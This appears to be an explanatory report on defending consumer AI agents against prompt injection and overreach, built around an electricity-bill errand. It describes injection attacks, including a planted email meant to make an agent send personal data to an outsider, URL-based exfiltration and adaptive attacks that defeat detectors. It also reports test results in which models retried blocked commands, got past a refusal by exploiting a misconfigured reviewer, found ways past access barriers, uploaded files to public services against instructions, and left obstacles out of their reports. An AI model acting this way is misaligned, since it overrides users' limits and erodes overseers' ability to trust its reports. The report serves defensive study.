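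A vendor can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score before the product acts on an item, but the product will then miss more attacks. Based on its Markdown results, BrowseSafe-Guard at its main threshold would catch about 94 of the 100 attacks in the million-page example and raise about 74,000 false alarms. At the second, more lenient threshold, it would catch about 84 and raise about 8,800.

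Vendors have a strong reason to accept that trade. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) argues that even modest false-alarm rates can make a safeguard unusable, because real traffic is often mostly harmless. In its published instructions for detector models, Perplexity tells them to prefer the "safe" label unless a page shows clear malicious intent. When BrowseSafe-Guard screened pages for an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it flagged 6.93% of clean pages, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 97.85% to 91.21%.

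But a missed attack can do much more harm than a false alarm. Leaving one promotional email out of a search does the user almost no harm, whereas a missed injection could expose years of bank statements. A vendor can therefore set a stricter threshold if its product only drops the suspicious item and carries on. The one-in-10,000 figure is also an average, and someone an attacker has singled out may face a much higher rate.

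Detectors are especially likely to mistake some kinds of harmless text for attacks. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found that a detector with an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data flagged about a third of harmless, security-related text from public sources. They chose this text to provoke false alarms, so the rate would be lower in normal use. Training on more examples of harmless but suspicious-looking text nearly eliminated false alarms on similar examples the researchers had prepared, but many remained on the text from public sources. Even with adjusted thresholds, none of the three detectors they trained reached an F1 score of 0.95 while keeping false alarms on this text to 10% or less.

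### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that screening is poorly suited to the most effective attacks. Early prompt injections often contained blunt orders, which a classifier can learn to recognise. The most effective ones now resemble the messages con artists send. OpenAI says that screening systems do not usually catch these, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie and the classifier often lacks the context it needs.

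OpenAI gives the example of an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, but it was written to make ChatGPT send an employee's name and address to an outside service. In tests with one particular user request, it worked 50% of the time. A classifier could scan the full text of such an email and still be unable to determine whether the restructuring was real or whether the company used that service.

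The electricity-bill errand could raise the same difficulty. An email might ask for recent statements as part of a billing review. The utility and a thief could word that request identically, so telling them apart would depend on who sent it and where the statements would go. A check on the proposed action has more information, because it can compare the recipient with what the user asked the agent to do.

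OpenAI's argument is convincing for carefully written attacks, but screening still has some use because many real attacks are crude. Google searched an archive of the public web and found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and a small number of attempts to steal data, but no significant number of advanced attacks. The archive excluded most social media and did not cover private email. Google also found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025 and expects attacks to become more sophisticated.

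Screening can remove much of this low-effort material. BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.53% of the original injection pages in one test of an agent. But well-trained planners already resist most such attacks, so the benefit of screening depends on the model it protects, as Anthropic's browser tests of Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 showed.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences, most with attack success rates above 90%. They still consider detectors a useful but limited part of a broader defence. Detectors are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

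### Adaptive attackers since 2025

Chen and colleagues tested screening against an automated adaptive attacker. They ran the same 1,024 tasks on an agent using Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with and without BrowseSafe-Guard. The table gives the share of tasks in which the attacker reached its goal within the allowed number of attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Without screening | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
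| 1 | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| 8 | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| 64 | 93.55% | 84.18% |

Screening cut the success rate of unrevised attacks by about two-thirds, but a persistent attacker still succeeded on most tasks. Of the 862 successful attacks, 848 were on pages that the detector had passed as clean. The choice of planner mattered more than whether pages were screened. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the planner and no screening, attacks succeeded on 30.66% of the same tasks within 64 attempts, far fewer than with the screened Gemini agent.

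*WARD* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a web-agent detector trained against progressively stronger adaptive attacks. The paper reports strong robustness, including against attacks on tasks very different from the detector's training, such as summarising documents and writing code. BrowseSafe-Guard, by contrast, was trained on a fixed collection of injections, which both OpenAI's GPT-Red researchers and Nasr and colleagues consider weak preparation for an adaptive attacker. But *WARD* and *BrowseSafe++* used different attackers and tasks, so their results do not show how much of the difference came from the training.

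Chen and colleagues gave their attacker detailed feedback on every failed attempt. A stranger emailing someone would not get that feedback, but could open an account with the same product and practise there first. Screening would slow that practice. In the Gemini test, it raised the average number of attempts from 9.73 to 16.98, counting each failed search as 64 attempts.

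## Checking actions and asking the user for approval

A planted email that fools both the classifier and the planner does no harm until the agent acts on it. An action check reviews what the planner proposes before software carries it out, and for some actions the product also asks the user for a confirmation, which is approval of that specific action. Both protections can stop overreach as well as attacks, but only if a model or the user recognises that the action is wrong.

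### Google's two action checks

Google's agent uses Policy Guardian to check work on its own cloud computer and the Action Safety Agent to check its dealings with websites and connected apps.

In the electricity-bill errand, the agent writes a script that reads the downloaded statements and compares hourly consumption with peak prices. Policy Guardian inspects the script, and the command that starts it, before anything runs. It first applies deterministic rules, which are ordinary software and give the same result every time. Routine operations pass these rules quickly. Ambiguous or riskier commands go to a language model, which judges them against the user's request and the session history. Google says Policy Guardian can then block the command, ask the user, or send feedback to the planner so that it tries a safer approach.

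A fixed rule can reliably keep the agent out of the computer's system folders, whatever the planner proposes. But if the script fails because old files are in the way, and the planner proposes deleting a folder, the judge has to decide whether to allow it. The right decision depends on what the folder holds and what the user asked for, and the judge can get it wrong. The judge also never checks a harmful command that the rules misclassify as routine.

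The Action Safety Agent blocks some tasks early on, such as sending spam or buying in bulk. Later, just before any action that would change something on a website or in a connected app, it compares the user's original request, the steps taken so far and the exact details of the action. In the electricity-bill errand, it might compare the following:

| Input | Planted email | Unrequested tariff switch |
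|---|---|---|
| Original request | Find out why last month's bill was $389 | Find out why last month's bill was $389 |
| Steps so far | Searched the inbox and read twelve statements and a promotional email | Read the statements and opened the utility's page on tariffs |
| Exact action | Forward the statements to an outside address | Submit a change to the off-peak tariff |

Neither forwarding the statements to a stranger nor changing the tariff helps explain the bill. The check can detect this without knowing why the planner proposed either action. A content screen can't catch the tariff switch because the utility's page about off-peak prices is genuine and contains nothing to flag.

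The comparison is harder when the request is vague. If the user had written "get our electricity costs down", switching the tariff might be what they wanted. The check may also lack the facts it needs. If the user asks the agent to send the statements to their accountant, Sarah, and the agent picks the wrong Sarah from the address book, the action appears to match the request. Google's post explains how both checks work but gives no figures for how many bad actions they stop or how many good ones they interrupt.

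### Auto-review and Custom Rules in OpenAI's dots

OpenAI's equivalent is Auto-review, which it first built for Codex, its coding agent. A second model reviews certain commands that would run outside the agent's sandbox, a computing environment that limits what the agent can reach. If the reviewer judges a command unsafe, it blocks the command and tells the agent not to try anything substantially similar. OpenAI added instructions to the reviewer's policy to suit the tasks that dots carry out.

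Dots can start work before the user asks, so there may be no request to compare an action with. OpenAI partly addresses this by restricting what a dot can do unprompted. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* quotes OpenAI's help pages from 30 September 2026 on "proactive research", in which a dot reads permitted sources and saves private notes. The tools for this research cannot directly send messages, change content through plugins, or control a browser or computer. If a dot notices overnight that the electricity bill has risen, it can save a note but can't use these tools to write to the utility.

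When a dot acts on what it has found, the usual checks apply, along with the user's Custom Rules, which set what the dot may do on its own. The user can loosen or tighten these rules, but neither the rules nor the dot can lift the limits on proactive research.

OpenAI published test results for Auto-review in its dots system card, which it added to its report on GPT-6 Astra on 29 September 2026. To create the test, OpenAI took records of its employees' dots at work and had GPT-6 Astra edit them so that a permitted action became a forbidden one. One such edit removed the part of a user's message that had allowed the action. This makes for a demanding test, because the reviewer has to notice missing permission rather than an obviously suspicious action. OpenAI created 30 cases in each of six categories:

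- sharing private information with people who should not have it
- deleting or damaging things beyond what the user intended
- spending money or entering agreements without sufficient approval
- misusing credentials or weakening security
- sending or publishing content beyond the user's instructions
- misreading whether the user had authorised an action.

OpenAI says the reviewer generally performed well, though slightly less well when authorisation was ambiguous. With only 30 cases in a category, one miss changes the score by more than three percentage points. OpenAI also replayed 5,000 unedited employee requests to measure how often the reviewer refused actions in ordinary use.

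An agent may also try to get around a refusal. OpenAI tested this by starting models in the middle of office tasks, just after Auto-review had blocked an action. With reasoning set to maximum, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured version of Auto-review. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the refusal, and it could not have been trained on this test because OpenAI built the test after Astra's training ended. Because dots work for long periods, OpenAI repeated the test with simulated time limits from four minutes to a year, and Astra completed no forbidden actions.

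### When agents ask for approval

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes confirmation prompts before critical actions in Operator, a browsing agent launched in January 2025. ChatGPT agent, which followed in July 2025, asked before finalising actions that affected the outside world, such as purchases and emails. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) also describes a "Watch Mode" for sensitive sites such as email and banking, in which the agent paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation. The user was therefore supposed to watch throughout. Dots are meant to work while the user is doing something else. The user may see only the agent's questions, so these matter more.

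In OpenAI's products, the planner usually decides when to ask for approval. OpenAI trains its models to follow a confirmation policy, written instructions on which actions need approval. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that the policy sits in the system message, the highest level of the instruction hierarchy, so the company can change it quickly if it finds a problem. However, a planner that has misread a task or followed a planted instruction may also fail to see that it needs approval. A separate check, such as Auto-review or the Action Safety Agent, gives the product another chance to stop the action.

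Google lets users grant a tool or site a standing "Always allow" permission, but the Action Safety Agent still reviews actions taken under that permission and asks for confirmation before high-impact ones. Users therefore rely on Google's judgement of what counts as high impact, and Google's post doesn't specify the threshold. Sending an email may be trivial or very harmful depending on what is attached and who receives it. Someone who has chosen "Always allow" for their email can't tell from the post whether forwarding a year of electricity statements would require confirmation.

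The user can also check on an agent between its questions. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Plus now includes Dots* describes an activity view that OpenAI was rolling out in December 2026. Tapping a dot's profile shows what the agent is working on and its recent results, and the user can delete tasks they no longer want. The view could reveal a mistake during a long task, but it can't recall an email the dot has already sent.

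### How often models ask when they should

OpenAI has measured how often its models ask for confirmation in situations that require it. These are the results for ChatGPT agent and for four later models, the newest of which is GPT-5.5 from April 2026:

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages | General confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 100.0% | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
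| GPT-5.3-Codex | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 94% |

ChatGPT agent also asked every time before changing permissions, such as those on a cloud document. The models were nearly perfect from the start on the actions that OpenAI considered most serious, and they improved little on the rest. OpenAI cautioned that the 91.0% for ChatGPT agent was an underestimate, because many of the apparent failures came from limitations of the test. Even a small failure rate matters for an agent that works all day. If a model has a 94% chance of asking each time, and each case is independent, there is a 71% chance that it will take at least one of 20 such actions without asking.

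Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT 5.5*, on his blog thezvi, that OpenAI's models ask about the things people care about most, but he worries that this may not extend to things nobody knew to look for. A change of electricity tariff is a good example, because it isn't quite a purchase or a message but can cost the household money for years.

These scores also don't measure how often a model asks unnecessarily. A model that asked before every click would score 100%, but its users would soon stop reading the questions.

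OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra on tasks in realistic email, messaging, browsing and sales software. The tasks were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. The table shows how often each model produced a harmful outcome, with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
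|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Private data leaked | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All harmful outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy helped GPT-5.6 Sol a lot, especially with money. Astra was already much more careful without the policy, so it improved less. The policy did not reduce Astra's data leaks, possibly because a purchase has an obvious final step at which to ask for approval, whereas an agent can reveal private information while filling in a form or sharing a document.

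Even with the policy, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant tests. This is consistent with earlier models' perfect scores for financial confirmations, because a model can reliably ask before an obvious purchase and still wrongly conclude, in a confusing case, that the user has already agreed to one. Because these tests are difficult, failures should be much rarer in ordinary use.

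In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI reported a workplace test in which the model's rate of unintended outcomes was 89% lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's and 74.7% lower than that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In the system card, the improvement over Sol is smaller, at 82% without the confirmation policy and about 63% with it. The 63% figure is more useful for consumers because they would use the model with the policy in place.

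*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also on thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving agents' work. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting what they had done. This matters for approvals because users often have little information besides the agent's own account.

### Overreach and accidental deletion

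OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 had a greater tendency to exceed its instructions in coding tasks. This tendency also appeared in a test of how models respond to barriers in office software, such as access-denied errors and notices that a content policy forbade something. OpenAI wanted the models to respect the barriers, but GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the outside checks that might have stopped the models. Mowshowitz concluded in *GPT-5.6*, on thezvi, that Sol was too willing to disregard users' restrictions and that this was worrying for practical purposes.

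An agent can overreach while pursuing an ordinary goal. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* describes two cases in which OpenAI's models uploaded material to public file-hosting services without asking the user, once to get citations and once to run an outside image search. In another incident, agents working together uploaded a workbook to a public service so that other agents could fetch it, although they had been instructed to use only local files. An action check could have compared each upload with those instructions.

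Deletion is a common form of overreach because many tasks involve tidying up. An agent may not know which files it created and which belong to the user, particularly if the user keeps working in the same folder. In OpenAI's tests of whether models avoid accidentally destroying data, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.76 out of 1 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.90.

OpenAI also tested whether models could undo their own changes after a long task without damaging work the user had done in the meantime. GPT-5.5 preserved the user's work in 57% of cases and perfectly reversed its own changes in 52%. The figures for GPT-5.4 Thinking were 53% and 18%. These were difficult cases, but anyone who asks an agent to restore a folder of family documents should have a separate copy.

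OpenAI had relied on extra instructions to be cautious to keep earlier models from overwriting data. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data without those instructions, because it also wanted the model to work more independently. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites, but matched it on a measure that also required finishing the task. The smaller GPT-5.6 models generally did worse on complex tasks.

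When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer of the more serious flags for misaligned behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval or gave automated jobs broader permissions than they needed.

The dots system card also reports tests of overreach over longer periods. In one, OpenAI changed the situation partway through a task, for example by withdrawing a permission. Dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 runs, including all 17 in which a permission explicitly changed. The limits were somewhat unclear in the four runs that OpenAI flagged. In another test, misleading notifications encouraged dots to draw unsupported conclusions or take inappropriate actions, and OpenAI found no misaligned behaviour in 151 tasks.

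Dots also had a severe misalignment rate of 0.84% on an especially difficult subset of the office tests. OpenAI had written a custom confirmation policy for dots and given it higher priority among the agent's instructions than the ordinary policy has in Codex. Astra had similar results in Codex with the ordinary policy, so the test provides little evidence that the custom policy made dots safer.

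Dots did less well when they had to keep the limits of several tasks separate. OpenAI gave them an initial task, five or ten related tasks and a final one. It often changed what they were allowed to do without telling them, so they had to infer the new limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. The dots caused no severe harm, but they exceeded the intended task in 8.6% of runs with five intervening tasks and 19.7% with ten. For example, they carried information from one task into another or edited a shared document.

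If every task had the same chance of a violation, going from seven tasks in total to twelve would have raised the rate from 8.6% to only about 14%. The actual increase was larger, which suggests that dots may get worse at keeping track of each task's limits as tasks accumulate. That is a concern for a product that people are meant to use for months. OpenAI argues that a reasonable user might not strongly object to most of these violations, but a user could reasonably object if a dot mentioned a medical appointment while rearranging a work meeting.

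### What the person approving can catch

The confirmation rates above measure whether the agent asks, but the user still has to give the right answer. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent is about to send an important message to the wrong person. It has a 98% chance of asking first, and the user has a 50% chance of noticing the mistake. Confirmation would then prevent 49% of these errors. Making the agent ask every time would raise this only to 50%, but helping users notice 90% of mistakes would raise it to 88%. When an agent already asks this often, further improvements in asking may add little.

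Users have good reason to pay less attention over time. If an agent asks ten questions a day and one in 1,000 concerns a mistake, the user will approve about 1,000 correct actions over 100 days for each one they should refuse. People stop reading prompts that have always been harmless, as they do with cookie notices. This habituation is often called approval fatigue when it results from too many requests for permission. It is especially dangerous here because the rare bad request looks almost the same as the good ones. For example, a payment of $839 to the utility differs from the correct $389 only in the order of two digits.

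The user can catch a mistake only if the approval question also includes the detail that is wrong. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* recommends that a dot show the full cost of a purchase, including shipping, taxes and recurring charges, and that the user approve the exact wording and recipients of an email. This is sensible because "Send the statements to your accountant?" sounds harmless, but the full address might show that the recipient is a stranger. Dots can make approved purchases with cards saved on retailers' websites as well as with ChatGPT Wallet, so the article recommends applying the same rule to every payment method.

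However, these rules are written in plain English, so a model has to interpret them. Users also can't detect every problem, even when the approval prompt is accurate. In the electricity-bill errand, an attacker might use an address that resembles the one for the utility's billing department. The user would see the correct documents and a plausible recipient, and may not remember the real address. A deterministic rule that allows messages only to addresses the user has already approved would be more reliable than asking a tired person to spot the difference.

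### Whether dots should ask less often

On 2 December 2026, OpenAI said that dots had become less likely to ask for permission the user had already given, while still checking before important actions.

Asking for approval less often can be safer as well as more convenient. Someone who tells a dot to send the same weekly schedule to the same five people learns nothing from approving it every Friday, and each unnecessary question makes them less likely to read the next one carefully. Frequent interruptions may also lead users to grant blanket permissions or tell the agent never to ask. OpenAI's human testers tried dots with the instruction never to ask, and changes to the confirmation policy mitigated the problems they found in the scenarios they tested. But a user who gives that instruction still loses much of the benefit of approval.

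The argument against is that an agent can easily misjudge what the user has already permitted. A $100 budget for a coffee maker, an example from Tom's Guide, limits spending but doesn't tell the agent to buy one. Permission to send one email to the utility doesn't necessarily cover the reply. OpenAI's own tests somewhat support this concern, since Auto-review was slightly weaker when authorisation was ambiguous, and dots exceeded their limits more often as tasks accumulated.

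Asking less often is therefore easiest to justify when the action, recipient and amount all match something the user has approved before. If any of these has changed, answering a question takes the user a few seconds and may prevent a loss. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't say whether dots skip questions only when all three match, how many questions the change removed, or how many of those were necessary. The September test results don't show this either, because they cover dots running on GPT-6 Astra before the change, and OpenAI has since added other models.

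## Limiting the agent's access to accounts, money and data

Training, content screening and action checks depend at least partly on a model recognising a problem, and approval depends on the user noticing one. A limit on access can still work when both the model and the user miss the problem. If the agent has no way to send email, the planted message in the electricity-bill errand can't make it forward the statements, even if the planner follows its instructions. But that agent also can't email the statements to the user's accountant. It is difficult to find limits that prevent theft without also blocking tasks the user wants done.

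### Where the agent runs

By default, Gemini works in a cloud sandbox, which Google isolates using hardware. If the agent runs a bad command there, it may ruin its own copies of the electricity statements, but it can't delete the family photos on the user's laptop.

The sandbox doesn't protect the data and accounts that the user lets the agent use inside it. During the errand, the agent downloads the statements and works in a cloud browser where the user has signed in to the utility's website. If the agent is fooled, it could misuse the statements and the signed-in account without leaving the sandbox. The agent also needs an internet connection for the errand, so isolating it from the laptop doesn't stop it from sending data elsewhere.

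An agent in the user's own browser can reach much more from the start. OpenAI said that Atlas's agent worked in the user's browser with "the same space, context, and data". If the user was signed in to a bank and a pharmacy, the agent might be able to use those accounts. Parker (2025) warns in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that a compromised agent in a local browser can do severe harm because it could steal data from any site where the user is signed in.

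| Where the agent runs | What a fooled agent might reach | What isolation protects |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud sandbox | Files copied into the sandbox, connected apps and sites signed in to there | Files and open accounts on the user's computer |
| User's own browser | Sites where the user is already signed in | Most files outside the browser |
| User's desktop | Local files and programs the agent has permission to use | Anything the user or operating system has blocked |

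Products can combine these arrangements. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) reports that Google connected its cloud agent directly to Chrome in August 2026. Someone who chose a cloud agent to keep the agent out of their browser should therefore check which connections they have turned on.

### Signing in

The simplest way to protect an account is not to sign the agent in to it. A logged-out agent can compare published electricity tariffs, but it can't change the user's tariff, even if a web page contains instructions to do so. To find out why last month's bill rose, the agent needs private records, but the user could download the statements and give it only those files. That takes a few minutes and keeps the agent out of both the inbox and the utility account.

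If the agent does need an account, the user can sign in without telling it the password. When Gemini reaches the utility's sign-in page, it pauses and gives the user control of the live cloud browser. The user signs in and then returns control to Gemini. It does the same when a site asks it to create an account. On the web and on Android in the US, Google Password Manager can also fill in saved logins on sites the user has approved. The password goes straight into the sign-in field, without appearing in the chat or reaching Google's models.

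Chrome's own agent has a similar protection. It asks for confirmation before Chrome signs in with a saved password, and the model has no direct access to the password. According to Parker, Chrome also asks before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information. It checks sites against a fixed list, so the planner can't override the check, but Chrome won't ask about a sensitive site that is missing from the list.

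If the model never receives the password, a planted instruction can't make it reveal the password. This prevents a serious kind of theft, because many people use the same password for several accounts. But after sign-in, the website treats the browser as the user's until the session ends. During that time, a fooled agent could change the contact details on the user's electricity account without the password.

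The user can reduce this risk by ending the session when the errand is finished. Google keeps logins in its remote browser, and users can clear them in Gemini's settings. Once they are cleared, Gemini has to hand over the browser again for the login if someone asks it to switch to an off-peak tariff.

### Buying something with ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It was initially limited to adults in the US with a ChatGPT Pro subscription and an eligible card. Suppose that a user wants a thermostat to keep the heat pump off during peak hours and asks a dot to buy one. Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card* and Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* describe the steps:

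1. The user adds a card once through a secure form rather than typing its number into the chat. The bank may ask for verification.
2. The dot finds a thermostat and prepares the shop's checkout page.
3. The user sees the merchant, the items, the total and the selected card.
4. The user approves the purchase with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check.
5. The card network issues a payment token, which is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date.
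6. The dot pays with the token through the shop's normal checkout, and the charge appears on the user's real card.

Neither the dot nor the shop receives the real card number. Business Today describes the token as single-use, so a thief who got it after the purchase should not be able to use it. The token does not check whether the purchase is the one the user wanted.

| What goes wrong | Does the substitute number prevent the loss? | What else might help |
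|---|---|---|
| Hackers steal the shop's payment records | Yes, the real card number is not in them | Not needed |
| A planted instruction asks the dot for the card number | Yes, the dot does not have it | Not needed |
| The dot orders the wrong thermostat | No | The item on the approval screen, or the shop's returns policy |
| The dot pays too much | No | The total on the approval screen |
| The dot pays a fraudulent shop | No | The merchant's name, if the user realises it is suspicious, or a card dispute |
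| The dot sends the order to an old address | No | Checking the shop's order page, because the address is not among the approval details Business Today lists |

The user's approval is the main protection against most of these errors, and it has the same weaknesses here as elsewhere. When a dot instead pays with a card saved on a retailer's website, the purchase may not use a Wallet token and so may not have the token's protections.

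A card dispute may help after a bad purchase. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that users keep their card's existing protection for eligible disputes, such as claims over defective items. But an agent's mistake may not fit the usual categories. If a dot orders the wrong thermostat and the user approves it without noticing, the shop has delivered what was ordered. Wallet keeps a record of what the user authorised, which would help the user if the shop charged for something else but could hurt their case if they approved the wrong item.

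Banks and retailers had anticipated such disputes. Fortune (2026) reported in June that they worried about overspending, wrong items and customers who denied authorising a purchase. Visa's Forestell told Fortune that a problem might arise between buyer and merchant even when both had done everything correctly, and that Visa was changing its token system and the data it collects to prevent this.

American Express has gone further by promising to cover some agents' mistakes. According to The Paypers, its Agent Purchase Protection, announced in April 2026, covers charges that result from a registered agent's error. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* limits the protection to eligible errors on US credit cards. The agent must also be registered with the company and send it the purchase intent that the cardholder authenticated. ChatGPT Wallet is the first product to integrate with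 the wider American Express system for agents, so coverage is plausible, but cardholders should confirm it first.

OpenAI expects users to eventually approve some purchases in advance, within limits on the amount, category or time period. Business Today says spending limits are part of the launch, while The Paypers says they are planned for later. A firm $150 limit would block a $389 payment regardless of the planner's output, but it wouldn't stop the dot from buying the wrong thermostat for $140. The user would also no longer see each purchase before it went through.

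Sellers can also prevent purchases the user wants. Help Net Security reports that some websites may block agents unintentionally and that fraud systems may reject legitimate orders. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) adds that Delta, United Airlines and Amazon ban purchases by agents.

### Source-sink analysis and Safe Url

In Willison's lethal trifecta, the way to influence the agent and the way to get data out match what security engineers call a source and a sink. In the electricity-bill errand, the spoofed email is a source. The ability to send messages or open links is a sink, which is useful but dangerous in the wrong context. In source-sink analysis, engineers look for combinations of the two and put controls between them.

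OpenAI compares this to running a customer service desk. A company expects some customers to lie to its staff, so it trains them and also uses software to limit the refunds that any employee can give. The limit caps how much the company can lose to a successful lie. OpenAI similarly wants to limit the damage when its models fail to resist manipulation.

Opening a link can leak private data because the web address can carry that data to the site's owner. The user may not see this happen, such as when the agent loads an image. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why the company didn't rely only on a list of well-known sites. Many trusted sites can redirect visitors to other sites, so a safe-looking link may lead to an attacker. A strict list would also block many harmless sites, and the frequent warnings would add to approval fatigue.

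OpenAI's alternative, Safe Url, checks the exact address rather than the site's reputation. OpenAI runs a web crawler that records public addresses and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If the crawler has recorded an address, it is unlikely to contain a user's secrets, so the agent can open it automatically. Otherwise, OpenAI either tells the agent to try something else or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

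In the electricity-bill errand, the agent could open the utility's public page about peak prices without a warning. An address made up to carry the user's account number would not match the index, but the private link to the user's statement probably wouldn't either, even though the user wants the agent to open it. The check is therefore easier to apply to public research than to work inside accounts.

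In March 2026, OpenAI said it used this approach, called Safe Url, for navigation and bookmarks in Atlas, which it has since closed, and for searches and navigation in Deep Research, its research report tool. Apps and documents that run inside ChatGPT use a sandbox that detects unexpected communications and asks for consent. OpenAI said the model refuses most known attempts to extract information from conversations, and Safe Url is meant to catch the rest.

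OpenAI promises only to prevent quiet leaks through the address itself. Safe Url doesn't make a page's contents trustworthy, and checking links can't stop a thief who persuades the agent to send the statements by email. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on a security researcher's blog, calls the change a significant improvement but notes that small amounts of information can still leak. It also points out that a good safeguard helps only where developers install it; OpenAI's Mac and iPhone apps had lacked an earlier version of this one.

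Google has similar rules. Gemini's rules run outside the model and restrict which addresses it can open or pass information to. They work alongside Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites. Google doesn't explain how Gemini's rules determine which addresses to allow. Chrome's rule is clearer and close to OpenAI's. According to Parker, it restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones.

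OpenAI can ask the user about an unfamiliar address, whereas Parker describes Chrome's rule only as a restriction. Asking lets more legitimate tasks continue, but it brings back the risk that the user approves a leak without reading the warning. A firm block avoids that risk but also stops some useful links.

### The same-origin policy

Browsers already enforce a same-origin policy, which stops a script on one website from reading another website's data. For example, a script on a site offering cheap heat pumps can't read the utility account open in the next tab. Two pages have the same origin only if their connection type (such as http or https), host name and port number all match.

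The same-origin policy restricts automatic transfers by a page's scripts, but it doesn't stop a person from copying a bill in one tab and pasting it into another. An agent can do the same thing automatically by reading the bill, keeping it in its history and later typing it into another site's form. The policy doesn't stop this because the browser handles it as ordinary reading and typing. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), a University of Washington study of seven browsers, found that some designs let a successful injection bypass the policy.

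In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an agent handle private information on one page and then visit another page containing a planted instruction. They used ten kinds of private page, including bank and pharmacy accounts, and five kinds of destination, including Reddit and Google Forms. They tried each of the 50 combinations three times per model on the commercial browsers.

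With Atlas running GPT-5.5, the requested private data reached the other site in 99 of 150 runs (66%). With Comet, it did so in 61% to 67% of runs, depending on the model. The tests favoured the attacker, though, because the agent had always just handled the data that the planted instruction requested. The web pages were also synthetic.

Data can also cross between sites without an attack. Wang and colleagues placed a private page inside another site's page and asked agents in BrowserOS, an open-source browser, to summarise everything and write the summary on the outer site. The agents copied private data to the outer site every time. This didn't happen when they visited the two pages separately and neither contained a planted instruction.

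Wang and colleagues proposed extending the policy to agents with a system called SOPGuard. When the agent reads information, SOPGuard labels it with its origin and applies the same label to anything the agent writes using it. Before the agent writes to a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with that page's origin and asks the user to confirm if they differ. In their tests in BrowserOS, SOPGuard eliminated violations and added 2% to 6% to the running time, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

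But website boundaries are a poor guide to what the user wants. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim et al., 2026) argues that many legitimate tasks need to move data between sites, and that some thefts happen within a single site. In webmail, for example, the electricity statements, the spoofed email and the Send button may all belong to the same origin. If the agent forwarded the statements to a thief, the labels would match, so SOPGuard would allow the message.

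Chrome instead limits which sites the agent can use for each task, through a design it calls Agent Origin Sets. A gating function decides which sites are relevant. The agent may only read some of these sites but may also act on others. In the full design, the model doesn't receive content from unrelated sites, even when it appears inside a relevant page, and information from any readable site can go only to a site where the agent may act. The gating function doesn't read untrusted web content, so instructions planted in a page can't influence it directly.

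For a tariff comparison, Chrome might let the agent read several suppliers' sites but click and type only on the site of the user's current utility, so it couldn't enter the user's bill into a form on any other site. In December 2025, Parker said that Chrome had started with a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. Either version could select the wrong sites for a task, and limiting the agent to the user's webmail wouldn't restrict whom it could email.

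### Information-flow control and CaMeL

Information-flow control is more precise because it follows individual pieces of information rather than whole websites. It tracks where each piece came from and restricts what that piece may influence and where it may go. The idea dates from the 1970s. In an agent, it could let the planner use a figure from the electricity bill in its answer but not send that figure to an address found in a stranger's email.

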